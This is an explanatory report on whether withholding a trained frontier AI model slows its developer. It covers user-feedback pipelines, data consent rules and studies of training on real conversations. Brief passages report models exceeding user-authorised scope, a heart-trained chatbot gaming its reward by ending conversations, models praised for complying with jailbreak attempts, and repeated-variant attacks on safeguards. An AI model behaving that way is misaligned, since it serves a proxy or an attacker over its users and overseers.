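# Does withholding a trained frontier AI model slow its developer down? Release decisions, user feedback and the pace of progress

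## What it means to withhold a trained model, and how that could affect progress

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is as capable, or nearly as capable, as any other model of its time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both train them. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. After training a model, the developer decides who may use it. It can sell access to anyone, limit access to a few partners, or keep the model for its own staff.

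A developer that withholds a trained model earns nothing from it and learns nothing about how the public would have used it. Both the money and the usage records could have gone into the next model. But withholding also frees the chips that would have served customers for use in research, and it keeps rivals from seeing the model's outputs. Whether the developer ends up slower depends on the relative sizes of these effects.

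### How a developer makes a frontier model

A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers in stages that partly overlap.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs a huge collection of text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it shapes how the model behaves and carries out tasks. Some of it shows the model good answers to imitate. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

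Reinforcement learning requires a score for each of the model's attempts at a task. If a program can check the work, for example by running tests on code or checking a sum, the developer has a verifiable reward and doesn't need users' opinions. No program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, so for work like that, developers train a reward model on human preferences and use it to score the replies. The attempts are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the same version of the model that is being trained. A customer's conversation with last year's model is not on-policy, which makes it harder to use in this kind of training. A developer can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. Owners use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and rivals can use it to add skills their models lack.

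Records of real use enter mainly in post-training, so their importance depends partly on how much that stage contributes. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later techniques draw them out. If so, a developer without users still has the main source of its model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more emphasis on the later stages, saying that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. The two accounts are compatible, but the second leaves more room for users to contribute to progress. It doesn't establish that they do, since a developer can post-train on verifiable rewards without users.

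During the last stages of training and afterwards, the developer tests what the model can do, how people might misuse it and whether it follows its instructions. After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model to ordinary customers. By then it has already spent the money for training, but it still controls inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model for customers or for its own staff.

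When a developer withholds a model from the public, its staff may well be using it already. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that it used its Claude Mythos Preview model widely inside the company during the later stages of development, after a 24-hour window for stress tests. A developer can thus decide separately whether to use a model internally and whether to release it, and withholding concerns the second decision.

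### Who may use the model

General release means offering a model to any paying or registered user, through an app or a programming interface that lets customers' software send requests to it. The weights may stay private, as with ChatGPT, whose users get replies but not a copy of the model. Limited access means offering a model only to selected outside partners or customers. Internal deployment means the developer uses a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders can also use it. Withholding means keeping a fully trained model from general release, by choice or by order, though the developer may still use it. A model that only twenty partner companies can use therefore counts as withheld.

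Researchers disagree about how to define internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this excludes a model that customers can buy but that the developer also uses to write its training code or generate its training data. They prefer to define internal deployment by the task the model is used for, and to call a model that outsiders can't use "unreleased".

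The wider definition of withholding is better for a question about speed. A developer can use its model as a research assistant whether it releases or withholds it, and the two choices differ only in how much computing power is left to run the model. The narrow definition would make the research assistant seem like a benefit of withholding alone.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text-writing model, was an early public case of withholding. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) described a model with 1.5 billion weights, which OpenAI declined to publish for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI instead began what it called a staged release. According to the forum post *Staged release*, it published versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million weights in February, May and August, and the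 full model in November. The intervals gave people time to look for misuse, and selected partners in AI and security had the larger versions in the meantime. When it published the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people had rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down. By the time OpenAI published the full model, withholding it could protect little, because others had already released larger models and replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a commentary from that year, mentions five groups known to OpenAI that had replicated the full model, as well as two Brown University graduate students who did so with no background in language modelling. By November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether developers should ever release some of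 their models, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

GPT-2 is a poor guide to what a developer loses today by withholding a model. OpenAI was giving the weights away, and people who download weights run them on their own machines and send no records back, so the company lost hardly any revenue or data by delaying for nine months. The term "withholding" has also broadened since then. *Staged release* points out that, for models behind a programming interface, it can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with a small group of users, or switching off some of the model's functions.

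### Withholding and pausing

A developer that withholds a finished model doesn't sell it, but can start training the successor immediately. This differs from pausing training, which stops work on the next model but lets the developer keep selling its current one.

OpenAI both withheld a model and paused training in the autumn of 2026, which makes the two easy to confuse. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. The company said the update "didn't quite meet the bar", including in staying within the scope that users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI also temporarily paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The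 replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November. In a case that involved only training, Anthropic put off a stage of pretraining to strengthen security, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports.

Pausing training for a month delays it by about a month, unless the staff find a way to catch up. Withholding a trained model causes no such direct delay, and its indirect effects can slow the developer down or speed it up. If OpenAI's next model turned out to be late, the pause could explain the delay even if the decision about GPT-6.1 had no effect.

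### Two kinds of progress

This report also distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability progress is about how capable the developer's best model is at a given date, whether or not it has been released. Product progress is about how well the developer's products serve their users.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in June that handles long spreadsheets much better than its predecessor, but doesn't release it until September. Office workers use the old model all summer, so product progress is three months behind. Meanwhile, the developer's own engineers use the new model, and the next one trains on schedule. At the end of the year, the developer's best model is as good as it would have been without the delay. Over longer periods, progress in products and progress in the developer's best model are harder to separate, because how a developer uses its models internally shapes what it can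 later sell, as Kwon and Casper stress.

They also need to be measured differently. Pachocki proposes tracking capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text held out of its training data. Lower perplexity is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. A developer can measure perplexity whether or not it releases the model.

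However, perplexity is essentially a score for pretraining, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), and Pachocki concedes that it misses the large gains from step-by-step reasoning. User feedback would mostly improve a model in post-training, so withholding a model could set a developer back without affecting its perplexity figures. Product progress is even harder to measure without a release. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

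### The comparison that the question needs

Withholding a finished model slows its developer if the same developer would have progressed faster by releasing that model. Let R(T) be the capability of the developer's best model at a later date T if it releases, and W(T) the capability at that date if it withholds. Withholding slows capability progress if W(T) is lower than R(T). The slowdown is the extra time d that the developer needs to reach the same level if it withholds, so that W(T + d) = R(T). If d is negative, withholding has sped the developer up. The same comparison works for product progress if R and W stand for how well the developer's products serve their users.

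A developer either releases a model or withholds it, so what would have happened under the other choice has to be estimated. Comparing developers that withhold models with those that release them is misleading because they also differ in money, staff and chips. A before-and-after comparison within one company includes the effects of anything else that changed at the time, such as a pause in training. Developers also do not choose at random which models to withhold. They tend to pick those that are unusually powerful or have a known fault, and either trait could itself affect when the next model arrives.

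Five channels connect the decision to later progress.

1. Feedback data are records of real use that can inform later training: requests, replies, ratings, edits, retries and task outcomes. Withholding cuts off this supply for the new model, which pushes towards slower progress, although users of the older models go on producing records.
2. Outside users come across faults that a developer's own testers miss. Without them the developer finds some faults later, and this too pushes towards slower progress.
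3. A developer can put a finished model to work on its own research. An OpenAI team, for instance, used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, according to a company statement that Charnock and colleagues quote. This pushes towards faster progress, but it counts in favour of withholding only so far as a developer can use the model more heavily when it has no customers to serve.
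4. Sales pay for computing power, so lost revenue pushes towards slower progress. Serving customers also takes up computing power, and a developer that withholds has that capacity free for training and experiments, which pushes the other way.
5. Rivals can study a released model and distil its outputs. Withholding denies them this and protects the developer's lead, though it does little for the date of the developer's own next model. Even the perplexity figures, Pachocki acknowledges, gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

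The choice of T can change the answer, because these channels work at different speeds. Spare chips can go to research within days. Feedback isn't used until the next round of post-training, and lost revenue may not matter until the developer has to pay for its next data centre. Withholding a model could therefore leave a developer further along after three months than releasing it would have, but further behind after two years.

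## How user interactions become training signal

A model's weights don't change while it chats with users. It seems to remember earlier parts of a conversation because the software sends it that text again. Before a conversation can improve a later model, the developer has to keep a record of it, have permission to train on it, and turn it into something that training software can score. Many conversations don't meet all three conditions, so the number of people who use a model is a poor guide to how much its developer can learn from them.

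### From the screen to the training set

Suppose a tenant who subscribes to Claude Pro, one of Anthropic's plans for individuals, asks Claude to write a letter to their landlord about a broken boiler. The first draft sounds like a legal threat. The tenant asks for a friendlier version, changes one sentence of it and clicks the thumbs-up button.

Anthropic's servers log the exchange. According to Anthropic, training may use the entire conversation and any style settings. It doesn't include raw files from a connected service such as Google Drive, unless the tenant pasted their contents into the chat. If the tenant had opened an incognito chat, Anthropic would not have used it to improve Claude, even with the training setting on.

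The company also needs permission. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four cases in which an individual's chat can be used for training: the user has allowed it in the settings, the safety systems have flagged the chat, the user has submitted it as feedback, or the user has joined a scheme such as the Trusted Tester Program. The thumbs-up would therefore make this conversation available even if the tenant had refused permission in the settings. Flagged chats are used more narrowly, mainly to improve the detection of misuse.

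Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). A chat kept for 30 days may well be gone before the next round of post-training starts, while one kept for five years can be used to train several generations of models. Anthropic's *Model training notice* confirms that the company may reuse the same material for newer versions. If the user deletes a conversation, Anthropic won't use it in future training. Turning off the training setting later has a weaker effect, because the data stays in any training that has already started, as Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains.

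The next step is to remove personal data. Anthropic separates the chat from the user's ID before anyone reviews it, uses software to filter or obscure sensitive details, and limits access to a small number of staff involved in training, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. The developer loses some information under privacy rules like these. For business accounts, Anthropic promises in *Is my data used for model training?* not to combine a rated chat with the same person's other chats, so the record can't show that a customer came back a week later because the advice had failed.

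A developer would normally then filter what is left, removing duplicates, spam and attempts to manipulate the model, and sort the rest by type of task. A few thousand difficult requests may be more useful than a million greetings. The filtered record still needs a label that marks one reply as better than another. The tenant's reactions can provide it, or the developer can pay people to label the replies. Anthropic's training notice describes a procedure in which the model writes several replies to one prompt and human reviewers rate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. With that method, a developer can keep the tenant's request and discard both letters the tenant saw.

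### What a user's reaction reveals

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives deliberately, either by rating one reply or by choosing between two. Ratings are easy to interpret, but they come only from people who bother to click, and those people may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Users can also rate only what they are able to judge. The tenant can tell that the letter is polite but probably can't tell whether it cites the right law, so users can give a thumbs-up to a reply that is confidently wrong or that flatters them.

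A choice between two replies is a cleaner signal in one respect, since both answer the same request and neither looks good merely because the request was easy. But a user who wants to get on with the task will choose quickly, and may favour the longer reply, the better-formatted one or the one that appears first.

Implicit feedback is user behaviour that the developer has to interpret. It takes no extra effort from users, so it covers many people who never rate anything. If a programmer accepts a block of code, it presumably looked right, but a bug may surface later. Edits are more informative because they show what the user wanted instead, but people also edit to suit a house style or because they have changed their minds. A retry usually means that the reply disappointed the user, but some users retry to get more options to choose from. Abandoned tasks are even harder to interpret, because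 a user who stops responding may have got what they needed or given up.

User requests are biased too, because people stop asking for things the model does badly. The log therefore contains few examples of the tasks on which a better model could improve most.

### From a preference to a new model

To use preferences at scale, the developer trains a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The usual training method takes pairs of replies to the same request, one that a person preferred and one that the person rejected, and adjusts the reward model to make this loss small:

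loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first reply, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model gives the friendly letter 2.5 and the threatening one 1.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the friendly letter is σ(1), or about 73%, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Equal scores would give a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69, while reversed scores would give 27% and 1.31. Training therefore makes the largest corrections where the reward model is confidently wrong.

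The loss depends only on the gap, so to use a thumbs-up on a single reply, the developer needs either a second reply to the same request or a different loss. The tenant rejected the first letter and approved the second, but the second followed an extra instruction to be friendlier, so the two letters didn't answer the same request. A more careful developer would give the model the full instruction, collect two new letters and ask someone to compare them.

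The formula also passes on the biases of the people who choose. If 73% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the average loss is lowest when the reward model scores A about one point above B, whatever people's reasons. If people pick the longer of two equally good letters 73% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the longer one about a point higher.

The developer then uses the reward model's scores in reinforcement learning. It can also use the tenant's corrected letter directly, as an example to imitate. Before releasing the new version to everyone, the developer can test it on a random group of users while the rest keep the old one. Staff then compare how often each group retries, edits or gives up. If the new version does better and causes no new problems, they release it to more users in stages.

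Live tests need a lot of traffic to detect small improvements. If a new version lowers the retry rate from 10% to 9.5%, the developer needs about 55,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A popular chatbot can supply them quickly. Withholding a model rules out a live test with the general public, and a programme with a handful of partners may take months to collect that many conversations.

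### Why feedback on an old model goes stale

A developer that withholds its newest model still collects records from customers of the previous one. How much those records help depends on which parts the developer uses.

User requests keep most of their value when a new model replaces the old one. Tenants will still have broken boilers next year, and the developer can give the new model the same request and score its reply. This produces on-policy data, meaning data from the model being trained, from an old conversation. The developer can also use the requests as tests. A user's corrected version of a letter also loses value slowly, because it shows what a good result looks like, whichever model wrote the draft.

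Ratings of old replies lose their value faster. Suppose the old model often got dates wrong, and users preferred the letters that got them right. A reward model trained on those choices learns to give letters with wrong dates lower scores. If the new model never makes that mistake, its letters differ in other ways, perhaps in how well they anticipate the landlord's objections, and the old choices provide little information about those differences. The later turns of a conversation also lose value, because a remark like "no, the other column" makes sense only as a reply to the old model's mistake.

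The problem is easiest to see in the mathematics of reusing old replies directly. To estimate how the new model would do from rated replies that the old model wrote, a developer can give each reply an importance weight: the probability that the new model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. If the new model is twice as likely to write a reply, that reply counts double. Models write one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The weight is therefore a product as well:

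w = (p_new(token 1) / p_old(token 1)) × (p_new(token 2) / p_old(token 2)) × …

If the new model is 2% more likely than the old one to choose each token in a 200-token reply (roughly 150 words), every ratio is 1.02 and the reply's weight is 1.02^200, or about 52. If every ratio is 0.98, a reply of the same length has a weight of about 0.018. The first reply then counts nearly 3,000 times as much as the second, although the two models differ by only 2% on each token.

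In practice the ratios vary from token to token and partly cancel out, but the spread of the weights still grows with length. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then 100,000 old replies of 200 tokens carry roughly as much information as 13,500 fresh ones. If the replies are 1,000 tokens long, 100,000 old ones carry only as much as about five fresh ones. The loss is greatest for long sessions, such as those in which a model works through a programming task on its own. A developer can cap the weights so that no single reply dominates, but this biases the estimate towards the old model's behaviour.

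A developer that withholds a new model therefore mainly loses users' judgements of that model's own work and the requests people would make only of a more capable model.

### Whose conversations a developer may use

Consent rules reduce the supply before any of this starts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat individuals differently from businesses, although Google's line for software developers depends on payment. The main rules appear in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, in the Anthropic policies above and, for customers who connect their own software to Google's Gemini models, in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. (An API is a programming interface.)

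| Company | Individuals | Businesses and software developers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on business plans or API traffic unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on Free, Pro and Max chats, including Claude Code sessions, if the user's setting allows it | Doesn't train on business plans or API traffic unless the customer opts in or submits feedback |
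| Google | May train on Gemini app chats if the Keep Activity setting is on | May train on unpaid API traffic, but not on paid traffic |

OpenAI's default is the most favourable to training. Its *What if I want to keep my history on* states that data sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. A user who has opted out can still make an entire conversation available for training by rating one reply. OpenAI's policy states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, but the company gives no figure for how many it uses. Codex, its programming tool, has a separate control for the full environment in which it works, so permission to use a chat doesn't automatically extend to all the surrounding code.

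By contrast, OpenAI does not train by default on data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces or its API. The company says an organisation can volunteer data, but the feedback button in OpenAI's testing page for API customers is off until an account owner enables it, and customers with a zero-retention agreement can't join the sharing schemes.

Anthropic's rule on training with individuals' chats used to be stricter. In December 2024 it trained on neither consumer nor business chats by default, as Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported, though it could use a chat that someone had rated. On 28 August 2025 it announced the present rule for individuals. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, after which they couldn't go on using Claude until they did. The change applied only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions, so it didn't let Anthropic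 train on its whole archive.

Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for a project that tracks companies' terms, described it as a move from opting in to opting out. On Wheeler's reading, Anthropic may train on users' chats unless they opt out, which matters for people who pay little attention to the setting. Either way, the change covered programming sessions as well as chats, and it probably increased the supply of training data considerably.

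Anthropic's business customers can still contribute data voluntarily. *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme through which organisations can offer Anthropic their Claude Code sessions. An employee's thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also send a chat to Anthropic, which keeps it for up to five years, but the account's owner can remove the rating buttons.

When an individual user turns Keep Activity off, Google doesn't train its models on future chats unless the user sends feedback, according to the privacy notice reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such terms. Google can still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, as it states in its May 2026 guidance, and human reviewers may still see some chats for safety purposes. Google unlinks chats from the user's account before review and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes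 the originals, Notebookcheck reports.

Google may use software developers' unpaid API traffic to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. In the April 2025 version of its terms, Google ruled out using prompts or replies from paid traffic to improve its products. A programmer may therefore supply training data while testing an idea on the free tier, but not when running the finished product on a paid account.

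Developers have changed these defaults in both directions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that API customers had submitted, and it kept using API data by default until March 2023. Anthropic made the opposite change for individual users in 2025. How much feedback a developer can collect therefore depends on its current terms as well as on its releases.

### The retention rule for Claude Fable 5

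Some organisations had an arrangement with Anthropic, called zero data retention, under which it didn't store their prompts and replies. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring them to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5, even through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Nothing changed for individual subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for storing the conversations. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Some attacks on those safeguards become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. By default no employee can read the stored conversations.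 A small group of approved reviewers can open them in some cases, such as when the automated systems flag something, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

Storing customers' data doesn't give Anthropic permission to train on it. Anthropic told customers that it would not use the retained data to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added that the company had never trained on business data without explicit permission and never would. These are the company's own assurances, but they match its standard business terms. They may still allow Anthropic to train systems that detect misuse, since that is a safety purpose, and it does train such systems on flagged chats from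 individuals. This training could make Claude safer to sell without making its successor more capable.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, objected to having their data stored even for safety. Anthropic responded with a system that will let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and offered eligible customers zero retention until the system is ready. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum retention period for every model it listed, including the new Fable 5.2, with zero retention as a temporary exception for eligible organisations.

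The dispute may also have reduced Anthropic's sales. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, mentions Fable's retention terms among several reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. If businesses resist 30 days of storage for safety checks, a developer that demanded the right to train on their work would probably lose more sales.

### How much training data a release yields

Let b be the share of a model's conversations that come from businesses, c the share of individuals' conversations that the developer may train on, and s the share of business conversations that customers volunteer. The usable share of all conversations is then:

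u = (1 − b) × c + b × s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that businesses account for 80% of conversations, that individuals allow training on 60% of theirs and that businesses volunteer 1%. Before any filtering, the developer may then train on about 13% of all conversations. If businesses accounted for only 20%, it could train on about 48%, almost four times as much from the same traffic.

User counts can also mislead, because one company's software may send more requests in an hour than a person types in a year. A release can therefore bring in a lot of revenue or use a lot of computing power and still produce only a modest amount of training data. The exclusion of business data also covers some of the most useful records, such as long professional tasks with a clear outcome. Programming tools for individuals are an important exception, since both OpenAI and Anthropic may train on those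 sessions if the subscriber's settings allow it.

Under ordinary business terms, a developer gets no training data from its customers by default. By withholding a model, a developer that sells mainly to businesses therefore gives up fewer conversations it could train on than its total traffic suggests. Limiting access to selected partners yields even fewer such conversations. If those partners are companies on ordinary business terms, the developer would have to negotiate for training data, however heavily they use the model.

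## How much real-use data improves the next model

Records of real use help a developer move faster only to the extent that they improve its next model. Most published gains are small, and most are in fit, meaning users like the replies more or have to correct them less. Gains in capability, meaning the model can do tasks it used to fail, are rarer and come from experiments on small models. User feedback has also made at least one widely used model worse.

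### Training on live users

Meta ran an unusually well-controlled experiment on its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can add a heart to a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three learned from the same helpfulness and safety scores, which came from reward models trained on the judgements of paid annotators. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

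The weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Hearts were rare to begin with, so the 28% increase comes to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 9.7% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

The replies had become more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so the model's fit to users' preferences improved only narrowly. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The share of replies containing the word "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the highest weight on hearts, which sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so training had favoured replies that ended conversations.

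Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses its customers' behaviour more directly. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

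0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The method needs on-policy data, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects the data for the next training step within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) suggests that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, while the number of unwanted ones fell. If programmers had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, for instance, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model showed. Programmers would notice that, but the improvement is mostly in when the model interrupts them.

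Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor added live training because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights and runs its benchmarks to check that nothing has got significantly worse.

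In a live test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, follow-ups from dissatisfied users fell by 3.13%, and the delay before replies fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no sample size or margin of error. Edits could also last longer because the model programs better, so the test doesn't rule out a gain in capability, but Cursor didn't claim one on its benchmarks. On Cursor's figures, a developer that withholds a model would forgo improvements of a few per cent in how well the product suits its users, though many rounds of training on user data might add up to more.

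The size of a gain also depends on what the developer counts as success. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first tuned its Copilot programming assistant to maximise the acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept. A new custom model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, but GitHub's figures don't separate the effect of user data from other changes to the model.

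### Experiments on public chat logs

Outside researchers can't train on ChatGPT's private traffic, so they use conversations that people have agreed to share. The best-known collection, WildChat, contains over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) sorts WildChat's user messages by type. In about 27% of them, the user tried again and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% contained praise. Usable criticism is therefore far more common than one would expect from Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies.

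Researchers disagree about how much this criticism helps. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took requests whose original replies had drawn complaints and used a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, to write new replies. For one training set they gave it only the request, and for the other they also gave it the original reply and the complaint. They then trained two older models with 7 billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. Since the same model wrote the new replies in both sets, the difference in results shows roughly what the complaints added.

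Training with the complaints in the WildChat data raised Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, it lowered Vicuna's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral's from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

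Praise was even less reliable. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and users were praising the model for complying.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes the poor results to how they were scored. The researchers took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the criticised replies, with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the corrected reply only 34% of the time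 for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Both benchmarks in the study by Liu and colleagues use a language model as judge, so they may have missed some real improvements.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revised replies without training a model, so their result shows that complaints contain information, but not that training on them produces a better model. The comparison also favours the revisions that used the complaint, because it measured success by whether the reply dealt with that complaint. On the real conversations, human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts. Many complaints also reflect one person's taste, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Only 48% passed a filter for complaints that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

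Two models are too few to show whether feedback becomes more or less valuable as models improve, and the comparison between these two depends on the measure. The larger model fixed 70% of the problems unaided and gained fewer percentage points from the complaints, which could mean that stronger models need users less. But the complaints removed almost two-thirds of the larger model's remaining failures, compared with just over a third of the smaller model's.

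Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did train models on real conversations, using a method that needs no ratings. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects that they wanted only one word. The researchers show the model this objection alongside the original request and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its first reply. The training signal for token i is

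A(i) = log [ p(token i, given the request and the objection) / p(token i, given the request alone) ]

A user's objection lowers the probability of the unwanted words, so A(i) is negative for those words and training makes the model less likely to write them. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random.

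| Benchmark | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on selected conversations produced small gains in every area tested, including mathematics, coding and knowledge, which reflect a model's capability more than its fit to users' requests. Training on random conversations improved only how the model handled requests. There was no comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on other data, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training itself rather than from the user conversations.

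A developer that withholds a new model could go on learning from customers' reactions to an older product, provided that it didn't train the new model to copy the old one's answers. The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are much older than Qwen3, but the users' follow-ups still helped the newer model. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the old replies cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

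Jin and colleagues at Meta also reused old conversations. They kept the WildChat users' messages, discarded the GPT replies and had Llama-3.1-8B write new ones. One version of the trained model reached a 77.9% win rate on AlpacaEval, which again mostly measures how well a model handles ordinary requests. A separate experiment produced the clearest capability gain of any of these studies, raising average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but its users were simulated. No public collection of real people correcting a model's reasoning existed, so the researchers generated comments that pointed to a faulty step, based on mathematics solutions that annotators had already marked. A developer could generate such comments without releasing anything.

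### How quickly the returns diminish

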